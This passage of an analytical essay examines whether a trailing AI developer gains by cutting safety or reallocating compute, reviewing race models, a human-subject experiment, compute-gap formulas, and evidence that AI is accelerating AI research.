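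Money also doesn't help a laggard much if the leader can wait and adopt the winning choice later. TSMC did not have to match Samsung's new transistor in 2022 because its own older one still attracted customers, and it switched when its version of the new one was ready. Samsung's larger wafers gave it a longer-lasting advantage because rivals had to build or refit factories to copy them, at a time when many were short of money.

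### How AI compares

A leading-edge chip factory costs around $20 billion, and the largest AI data centres cost at least as much. But an AI developer can reuse its chips after a failed training run, while a chipmaker with a faulty process may be unable to use its factory profitably until engineers fix the fault.

AI research also moves faster. Developers can test many ideas on small models in days or weeks before committing to a large training run, so a failed idea should set them back by months at most. A laggard can make more attempts in the time available, but so can the leader.

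Know-how leaks out of companies in all these industries. Franco and Filson cite a count showing that former employees of disk drive companies founded about 40 new ones over 20 years, roughly a quarter of all entrants. One maker, Shugart, had seven such descendants, including the four largest American firms selling drives to computer makers in 1991. In semiconductors, at least 29 companies that entered between 1955 and 1976 had a founder who had worked at Fairchild. Franco and Filson also found that technical ability, rather than size, made a disk drive firm more likely to produce such companies.

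Chipmaking know-how is hard to use without the right factory, so even a company that hires the right engineers may need years to catch up. AI methods spread faster, because a developer can often try a new one on chips it already has. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model with comparable abilities, the following January. A leader could copy a laggard's discovery just as quickly if it learned how the method worked.

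Even without copying, a better-equipped leader could soon retake first place. Suppose the laggard in the opening example, with half the leader's compute, makes a discovery that puts it ahead by two months of the leader's work. It then returns to 71 percent of the leader's speed, so its advantage shrinks by 0.29 months every month and disappears after about seven months. The gamble wins the race only if the laggard is within seven months of the goal when it takes the lead, or if the discovery also speeds up its later research.

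## Cutting safety to close a gap: models and an experiment

Samsung and Intel mostly risked their own money when they gambled on new chip processes, but a trailing AI developer that cuts safety to gain time also endangers others. Economists and political scientists have modelled this choice by assuming that safety slows a developer down. They use these models to work out how large a gap a safety cut can close and what happens when the leader responds.

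### How much ground a safety cut can gain

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the simplest model. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level.

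A team that drops all its precautions lowers *s* from 1 to 0, which raises its score by one unit of capability. A laggard more than one unit behind therefore cannot pass a fully careful leader, however much risk it accepts. A closer laggard can pass, but only if its safety is below 1 minus the gap. If the gap is 0.2, it must accept more than a 20 percent chance of disaster.

One unit equals the delay that full precautions cause. The laggard in the opening example would finish nine months after the leader, so cutting safety could put it ahead only if full precautions added more than nine months.

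A laggard that can pass the leader may not want to. In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if it is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A laggard that trails a fully careful leader by a gap Δ has an expected payoff of just under 1 − Δ if it passes the leader and 1 − *e* if it loses. It will therefore cut safety to pass only if the gap is smaller than *e*. With an enmity *e* of 0.5, the laggard in the opening example would do this only if full precautions took more than 18 months.

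### How the leader responds

The leader can cut safety too. If both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader needs to cut only enough to make passing unattractive. Let *s* now be the leader's safety. To pass, the laggard must choose a safety level below *s* − Δ, so it can expect almost *s* − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the laggard values that success at 1 − *e*. It stays behind if

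*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as careful as it can without letting the laggard pass, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if the gap is larger than *e*. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) gives the laggard's safety as (1 − *e*)Δ/*e* when the gap is smaller than *e*. The two scores are then equal, and the leader wins because the model breaks ties in its favor, but it would lose if it were any more careful.

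| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach this point through a series of small cuts. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader might begin at full safety. The laggard cuts its safety to just under 0.8 and moves in front, and the leader then cuts slightly to regain first place. This continues until the laggard's safety is at 0 and the leader's is at 0.2. With enmity of 0.5, the laggard stops cutting at 0.2, because from there it would gain nothing by passing the leader.

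The trailing team never wins in this model, but the leader can respond to the threat by dropping most of its precautions. Without a rival, the leader would choose full safety. The danger is greatest when the teams are level, because both then drop every precaution.

If enmity is below 1, the prospect of a disaster restrains the laggard, because it can pass the leader only by being less careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race without this restraint. In its model, a catastrophe harms both sides, and this harm cancels out when each side compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. Both sides then race however large the catastrophe would be. A laggard might reason this way if it believed the leader was no more careful than itself.

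### What rivals know about each other

The leader's strategy depends on knowing how close the laggard is. Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with one in which each team knows only its own capability and another in which no team knows even that. They thought this last case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not which approach would lead to advanced AI.

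Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*. If *μ* is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting safety. A small cut lets a team win a few more races, but makes a disaster more likely in every race that it would have won anyway. Balancing these effects for *n* teams gives:

- *s* = *μ*/(*en*) if no team knows any capability;
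- *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) if each team knows only its own capability, *x*.

In both cases, safety cannot exceed 1. When teams know only their own capabilities, stronger teams are more careful, and the strongest team still wins. The table shows the chance of disaster when enmity is 1.

| *μ* | Number of teams | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
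| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so a careless team can win only if all the others are weak too. But a team that can also see its rivals' capabilities takes risks whenever one of them is close in capability, even if both are strong.

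The order of the last two columns can reverse if enmity is low. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and *μ* equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both. A leader that knows both capabilities needs a gap of only 0.5 to be fully careful, while a team that knows only its own would need a capability of 1.5, which is impossible when the maximum is 1.

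#### Adding luck

Because the highest score always wins in this model, even a tiny advantage is decisive. Emery and colleagues make the result partly a matter of luck. If the laggard's score is *d* below the leader's, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(*m* × *d*)),

where *m* measures how *decisive* a lead is. If *m* is zero, each team wins half the time. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

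When *m* is 5, the gap is 0.2 and both teams have the same safety level, the laggard wins 27 percent of the time. If the teams can then adjust their safety, enmity is 1 and each knows the other's capability, solving the model gives a safety level of 0.48 for the leader and 0.34 for the laggard. The laggard now wins 42 percent of the time. The chance of disaster is 58 percent, compared with 80 percent when the highest score always wins, because both teams keep more precautions when a small cut no longer guarantees victory.

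Luck also lets a laggard win from beyond the one-unit limit. With *m* equal to 5, a laggard that trailed by 1.5 units and dropped every precaution would beat a fully careful leader about 8 percent of the time. But if it won, its AI would be certain to cause a disaster.

Whether knowledge of rivals is dangerous also depends on *m*. When teams learn each other's capabilities, teams that are far apart can relax, while teams that are close race harder. With enmity of 0.9 and a *μ* of 1.44, for example, Emery and colleagues find that knowing both capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own if *m* is above about 6, and safer if *m* is lower. They agree with Armstrong and colleagues that the race is never more dangerous when teams know nothing about anyone's capability than when they know something.

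Emery and colleagues expect AI development to be more decisive if progress comes mainly from using more compute with known methods, and less decisive if researchers have many approaches to explore. A less decisive race would give the laggard a better chance of winning, as in the patent-race calculations, and less reason to cut safety.

#### When the loser can also cause a disaster

Emery and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness adds to the danger. This raises the overall risk because the loser is more likely to be a weak team that cut its precautions, and because each team has less reason to be careful when its own safety is only part of what prevents a disaster.

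If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and enmity is 0.9, giving the loser's safety as much weight as the winner's reduces the safety each team chooses by 45 percent, provided neither was already at full safety. This version fits the incidents of 2026 better.

### When catching up makes a laggard safer

In the models so far, capability is fixed and teams choose their safety only once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states learn over time. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. A state can deploy the technology or wait until it is better understood.

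Deploying the most capable version it can build gives a state the best chance of winning immediately, but also the highest risk of disaster. A version one level below the state's knowledge is safer but less powerful. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, so enmity again determines how much a state will risk to avoid losing.

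A simplified calculation shows when a laggard will deploy a risky system. Suppose its best version has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and a rival's win as a loss of *e* (the laggard's enmity), the expected loss is *e* from waiting and 0.1 + 0.6*e* from deploying, because the rival still wins in the remaining 60 percent of cases. Deploying is therefore better if enmity is above 0.25. If the laggard's version had only a 2 percent chance of winning and the same risk of disaster, enmity would have to be above 0.83.

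The full model includes the chance that the laggard catches up, but the condition is similar. In the main case that Stafford and colleagues analyse, the laggard gambles if enmity multiplied by the chance that its attempt ends the race, in either victory or disaster, is above a threshold. A laggard usually holds back if its technology is very weak or if it would find its rival's success tolerable.

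If a laggard that would have gambled catches up with the leader, the race can become safer. The laggard now understands the earlier version of its technology better and might be able to deploy it with, say, a 1 percent risk of disaster instead of 10 percent. If enmity is lower or the laggard's technology is weaker, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because the laggard was waiting while it was behind and now both states deploy.

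This contradicts Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a narrower gap never makes the race safer if teams know each other's capabilities. The results differ mainly because the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model can win while it is still behind, and learns to use the technology more safely as it advances. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close laggard affects the risk only by threatening the leader.

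AI developers learn over time, but if a laggard gains safety knowledge more slowly than the leader, as Gan assumed, catching up would reduce the risk less than it does in Stafford and colleagues' model.

#### The leader's haste and better safety methods

A laggard's willingness to gamble can also make the leader less careful. The leader may deploy early to win before the laggard causes a disaster that would harm them both. This motive disappears if a disaster harms only the state that causes it, but Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold.

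Better safety methods can also increase the overall risk. In one example with enmity of 0.3, Stafford and colleagues vary the chance that a state causes a disaster each time it deploys its most capable version. If this chance is below about 17 percent, both states always deploy that version. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can hold back until it catches up. Above 20 percent, the leader can hold back too, and both use a safer version if they draw level. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore lead both states to deploy technology they would otherwise have avoided. Once they are using their most capable versions, further safety improvements reduce the overall risk.

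In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) describe how a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait to learn from its rivals' experiments without taking the risk itself. A laggard that expects to learn this way has less reason to cut safety, as long as arriving second is still worth something.

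### Whether more competitors increase the danger

A race among several developers may be more dangerous than one between two. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so it falls from a third of *μ* with two teams to a sixth with five. If the leader knows its rivals' capabilities, a smaller gap leads it to take fewer precautions. Adding teams can instead make the race safer if teams know only their own capabilities and *μ* is large, because a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of weak teams.

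*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors make a race more dangerous. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the paper's model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

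In the model, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but firms race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Patent-race models often predict that a laggard will quit once it expects a loss. That prediction is weaker here because quitting would not protect the laggard from a catastrophe.

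In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, according to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety because developers can put more into both speed and safety. Limiting access to chips in such a market could therefore slow the race but make a catastrophe more likely when AGI arrives.

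Polborn (2025), one of the same economists, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* finds that the danger is greatest with two competitors if no competitor values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe. In the model, each competitor decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but the chance of catastrophe depends only on the least careful competitor.

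A player that is more careful than its least careful rival can therefore loosen its restrictions without adding any danger. As a result, all players end up equally careless, at a level that depends on the player most eager to win. With many players, a small loosening is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe is just as deadly. In an example where victory is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost and a small advantage in strength matters a great deal, Polborn's formula gives these results:

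| Number of players | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 2 | 42% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 21% |

These figures assume that players settle on the safest equilibrium. Maximum carelessness by everyone is also an equilibrium, because no player can reduce the danger by being careful alone.

The models disagree because an additional competitor has a different effect in each. In Polborn's earlier model, nobody starts ahead and loosening restrictions costs nothing, so a new player mainly reduces what each of the others can gain from carelessness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a new team may be close behind the leader. In the 2026 model, speed and safety both require resources, and competition shifts them towards speed. These features of the last two models seem relevant to AI, since developers differ in capability and need compute for safety research, which is a reason to expect a new competitor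 to increase the danger, especially if it is close to the leader.

### An experiment with human players

All these models assume that developers calculate their best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company developing a technology.

In every round, each player chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tied.

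Playing Unsafe therefore gained a player at most half a step per round on a rival. A player one step behind needed two Unsafe rounds to catch up with a rival who played Safe, and could not catch one who also played Unsafe. This resembles the limit in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader can always match a safety cut.

At the end, a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The main statistical analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

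| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no difference. They also expected a person's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate choice of gambles, to affect how often that person chose Unsafe, but it had no significant effect.

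The players in the 90 percent group lost many points because of their choices. Over nine rounds, the average length of a race under these rules, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 points each, and two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7 each. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 points each, slightly more than if they always chose Safe.

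Players in the 10 percent group did choose Unsafe more often, and the difference is statistically significant in a direct comparison. But Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group and 43 percent in the 90 percent group. The difference is no longer significant in analyses that account for nationality and other characteristics, so it offers only weak evidence that people respond to the level of risk.

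#### What happened when players fell behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players responded to their rivals. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. A player's first choice also helped predict later ones, although this result was weaker in the more detailed analyses.

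The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is mixed. In an analysis that accounts for each player's first choice, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34 percent after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. The *p*-value, which is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, was 0.048, just under the 0.05 cut-off often used for statistical significance. Without adjusting for first choices, the estimated effect is smaller and the *p*-value is 0.113.

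After a player had chosen Unsafe, the pattern reversed, and players further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that combines all these situations, players who were ahead also chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the effect is not significant. Players who often chose Unsafe tended to get ahead because of it, which could hide any tendency to take risks when behind.

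The title *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* therefore overstates the evidence. The paper acknowledges that these analyses were exploratory and do not establish cause and effect. The evidence that players copied their rivals' risk-taking is firmer, and it supports the concern that one developer's safety cut will lead others to make cuts too.

The rules also gave a losing player an unusual reason to choose Unsafe. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who was certain to lose could collect the higher payment for Unsafe rounds without risk. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment could not show whether people would be more or less careful if a disaster harmed their rival too.

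## What a smaller budget costs in months when AI does the research

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, two players who took the same risks moved equally fast. But a trailing AI developer with less compute than the leader falls further behind even if it makes all the same decisions about safety, and any extra risk it takes has to make up for that lost time.

### From chips to months

Gan's model of three racing developers includes a formula that converts a resource deficit into months. Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. It rises at the rate

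*φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^*ε*

Here *K* is the developer's total compute, *x* is the share it uses to make models more capable, and *ε* is the research elasticity. The function *φ*(*F*) represents self-improvement by measuring how productive research is when models of capability *F* help with it.

Gan assumes an elasticity of 0.5, so a developer needs four times the research compute to double its pace. Compute doubles every six months. A developer at full speed puts half its compute into research and completes the takeoff period in 18 months. The 18-month figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. All these numbers are illustrative, not measured.

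Every developer has to cover the same distance from 0 to 1, and gets the same help from its models at each level of capability. Each must therefore accumulate the same total of (*xK*)^*ε* before it finishes. If the leader has *k* times the laggard's research compute and both start level, the laggard finishes in month *T*, where

e^(*γT*) = 1 + *k*^*ε* × (e^(18*γ*) − 1)

(*xK*)^*ε* grows at rate *γ*. Under these assumptions it doubles every 12 months, so e^(*γT*) equals 2^(*T*/12). For the leader, *T* is 18 months and 2^(18/12) is 2.83. For a laggard with half the research compute, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59, which 2^(*T*/12) reaches after 22.1 months.

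| Leader's research compute compared with the laggard's | Laggard finishes in month | Delay in months | Delay if nobody's compute grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 times | 22.1 | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| 4 times | 26.6 | 8.6 | 18 |
| 10 times | 33.1 | 15.1 | 38.9 |

A compute deficit delays a laggard much less when compute is growing. In six months, a laggard with half the leader's compute will have as much as the leader has today. If it did nothing until then and followed the leader's path afterwards, it would finish six months after the leader. The delay is shorter than that because the laggard also makes progress during those six months.

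We estimated earlier that the company in the opening example needs 21 months to do what the leader does in 12, assuming that compute stays constant. If both companies' compute doubles every six months, the trailing company needs about 17 months, so it has to make up five months instead of nine. To tie, it would have to work about 1.6 times as fast as its resources would otherwise allow. With an elasticity of 0.5, this is equivalent to having 2.7 times as much research compute. A new method would therefore have to make the company's chips 2.7 times as productive in research, starting immediately and without the leader copying it.

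Other assumptions about growth change the delay only a little. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A laggard with half the compute finishes in month 22.4 if compute doubles every seven months, and in month 22.9 if it doubles every nine.

The elasticity is more uncertain, and it may rise as AI takes over research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. While people supply the labour, a company with half the leader's chips but an equal staff works at 0.5^0.45, or 73 percent, of the leader's speed. Once AI supplies all the labour, half the chips also means half the labour, and the company's speed falls to 50 percent of the leader's. This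 raises the delay in Gan's formula from 3.9 months to 5.4. The true delay is probably shorter, because extra AI workers will sometimes duplicate one another's work, but a laggard could no longer make up for a shortage of chips by hiring good people.

### Taking compute from customers

The formula depends on research compute, not total compute, so a laggard can catch up by using a larger share of its chips for research. Gan's full-speed developer puts 50 percent of its compute into research, 5 percent into safety, and 45 percent into serving customers. A laggard with half as much compute could match it by putting 100 percent into research. Of the extra 50 percentage points, 45 would have to come from serving customers, since safety uses only 5.

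If the laggard kept its safety research and stopped serving customers entirely, it would finish in month 18.3, about nine days after the leader. If it moved half of its customers' compute to research, it would finish in month 19.9. A laggard with a quarter of the leader's compute cannot catch up this way, because even with 95 percent of its chips on research it would need 22.4 months.

The leader can also put 95 percent of its compute into research. By Gan's calculation, it would then finish in 14.6 months, and the laggard would again be behind, by 3.7 months. The laggard's plan therefore works only if the leader is unwilling to give up its customers.

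Turning customers away is a financial gamble, like Samsung's spending on larger wafers. It need not endanger anyone else, but the company loses revenue while its bills continue. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $441.7 billion of compute contracts that Anthropic generally cannot cancel, including minimum payments it owes even if it leaves the chips unused. A developer with such commitments could stop serving customers for long only if investors, a parent company or a government covered the shortfall. Gan's model leaves out customer revenue, so it shows how much time the laggard would gain by turning customers away but not whether it could afford to do so.

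### What self-improvement does to a gap

In Gan's calibration, AI makes research ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start, for the same compute. But this speedup, *φ*(*F*), does not appear in the arrival formula, because the laggard gets the same help from its models as the leader did, only later. If the leader's takeoff period lasts 18 months, a laggard with half the compute finishes 4.1 months later whether AI speeds up research tenfold or not at all.

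Self-improvement can widen the capability gap between the leader and a rival even when the lead in time stays the same. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path exactly, three months later. Three months into the takeoff period, the leader has covered about 4 percent of the capability scale and the rival is at zero. When the leader finishes, the rival is halfway, so the gap has grown about twelvefold.

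A laggard that starts level with the leader but has half the compute is 44 percent of the way when the leader finishes. It finishes about four months later, unless the leader uses its more capable AI to stop it.

If a rival follows the leader's path three months later, its compute is also three months behind, which makes it about 29 percent smaller than the leader's at any moment. If the rival starts three months late but has as many chips as the leader, it finishes only 1.1 months after the leader, because it has more compute at each level of capability than the leader had at that level. It is 71 percent of the way along the scale when the leader finishes.

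A faster takeoff shortens the delay but also leaves the laggard less time to respond. A laggard with half the leader's compute finishes 2.7 months late if the leader's takeoff lasts nine months, and 5.4 months late if it lasts 36.

The gap in months can still widen for reasons outside the formula. A leader with better models may earn more and buy more chips, which increases *k*. It may also keep its best models for its own research, or learn sooner how to organise research around them.

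### Whether software can improve without more chips

In the arrival formula, compute grows at a steady rate. But if AI could improve itself quickly on the chips a developer already has, the first company to automate research might get much further ahead before a rival could respond.

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that automating AI research could make software progress accelerate. Better software lets the same chips do more AI research, which improves the software again, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, the feedback is stronger than the diminishing returns and progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson conclude from past progress in machine learning and other areas of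 computing that *r* is probably above 1.

If the first doubling takes four months and *r* is 2, each further doubling takes 29 percent less time than the one before, so five doublings take about 11 months instead of the 20 they would take at a steady pace. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and five take more than ten years.

Critics reply that, as Tadepalli puts it, "researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work". Eth and Davidson discuss this obstacle but do not think it is decisive. It does considerably raise the value of *r* needed for progress to accelerate. In the labour and compute equation above, better software with a fixed number of chips increases only the labour term, which has an exponent of 0.55, so *r* must be above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If *r* is 2, five doublings take about 19 months instead of 11, which is hardly faster than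 at a steady pace.

Each side could be right for a while. Researchers might ease the compute shortage by finding ways to learn more from small experiments, and then run out of new ways to do so.

A trailing developer with few chips has better prospects if Eth and Davidson are right. A single good idea could start a period of rapid improvement for it, although a leader that automated research first would probably reach that stage sooner. If the need to run experiments limits progress, a lead in capability grows more slowly, but the company with more chips still improves faster.

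### Evidence that AI is speeding up research

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

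METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than others do.

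METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it is unsure of this figure. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

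If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If better software and more training compute normally each contribute half of capability growth, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiment compute matter equally for software, with an exponent of one half each, labour has to increase ninefold (3²). New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies the researchers' work by about ten. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

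Tadepalli thinks this gives AI too much credit. A company whose researchers became more productive would want to give them more chips for experiments, which is consistent with METR's point about training compute. In the equation with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, tripling software progress takes about 7.4 times the labour if research compute stays the same, but only three times if compute triples too. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra research compute is counted. If that is right, a laggard with equally good AI tools but no spare chips would gain much less from them than Anthropic has.

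By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report for its newest model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Speeding up particular tasks doesn't necessarily speed up overall AI progress by much. The undated essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering work 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall progress by only about 15 percent.

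That essay also guesses that AI was helping Anthropic more than OpenAI, and Google DeepMind much less than either, because their internal models and ways of using them differed. Such differences could matter as much as chips. Suppose a leader progresses at 1.9 times the old pace, while a laggard three months behind stays at the old pace. After six months, the laggard would need 8.4 months to reach the leader's current position. If the leader's pace were only 1.4 times the old one, the laggard would need 5.4 months. The difference in pace would shrink if the laggard could buy access to the leader's models and use them in its own research. The essay suggests that Google DeepMind's staff may already have been using Anthropic's models this way.

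### Copying from the leader

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to produce similar output. This is cheaper than having a weaker model find good answers by trial and error. But the developer can only distill models it has access to, so it cannot copy a system that the leader keeps for internal use. The leader can also block accounts that send suspiciously many requests, or hide the reasoning behind its model's answers.

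A rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, and it can learn how to build the next model from published papers and former employees. Suppose the leader finds a method that makes its research compute twice as productive. A laggard with half the leader's compute is then effectively behind by four to one, until it learns the method and the deficit returns to two to one. Gan considers an extreme case in which every developer publishes its findings immediately and nobody can get ahead. If developers publish after a delay, the discoverer gets a head start equal to the delay.

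A laggard can catch up with the leader at once by stealing its model. A trained model is a set of files that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run. A laggard with half the leader's compute would finish in month 22.1 of Gan's scenario. If it stole the leader's best model in month 15 and used it as effectively as the leader did, it would finish in month 19.1. Stealing the model in month 17 would bring that forward to month 18.4. A late theft removes almost all of the leader's advantage, but the thief still finishes second because it continues from the same point with fewer chips.

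AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* applies this reasoning to China. It estimates that America leads by about four to eight months in raw capability, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms, and those sources would gradually run out. If China took twelve months to make four to eight months of progress, it would average one-third to two-thirds of the American pace, even with some copying at the start.

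The year is a judgment that depends on security. According to the AI Futures Project, American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so China might obtain superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. The group therefore suggests American companies might end up with a larger lead if they slowed down and spent the time improving security.

### Present leads and compute

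*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. His figure for the lead over Chinese models is somewhat longer than the AI Futures Project's, though the two ranges overlap.

A developer's position can also change with one release. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that Google's new model scored 53 in September, equal to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a model above its cheaper Flash class, and the last one had scored 30. Part of Google's apparent deficit may therefore have come from the timing of its releases. Public scores are weak evidence about the models that companies are still developing, which matter more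 in a race to automate research.

Figures on compute are just as hard to interpret. AIStockWire counts signed contracts worth $730 billion for OpenAI, $672 billion for Anthropic, $71 billion for Microsoft and $65 billion for Meta. OpenAI's total is about 1.09 times Anthropic's. If research compute differed by the same ratio, Gan's formula would put Anthropic about two weeks behind over the whole takeoff period. But these totals include optional amounts that the companies may never use. They also leave out chips a company already owns, so they are a poor guide to the resources of Google, which sells computing power to Anthropic.

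Anthropic's actual compute spending is quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's is tripling. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If two companies started with equal spending and kept up these growth rates, the faster-growing one would be spending about 1.5 times as much after 18 months. A resource deficit can therefore develop during the takeoff period even between companies that enter it with equal resources.

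None of these totals shows how much compute goes into research. A company that has twice its rival's chips but uses 25 percent of them for research is no faster than a rival that uses 50 percent. The AI Futures Project wants companies to share their compute allocations with the public or outside evaluators. Until they do, a trailing developer can only guess how much time it has to make up, and therefore how much risk it must take to do so.

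## What skipping safety steps gains and what it can cost

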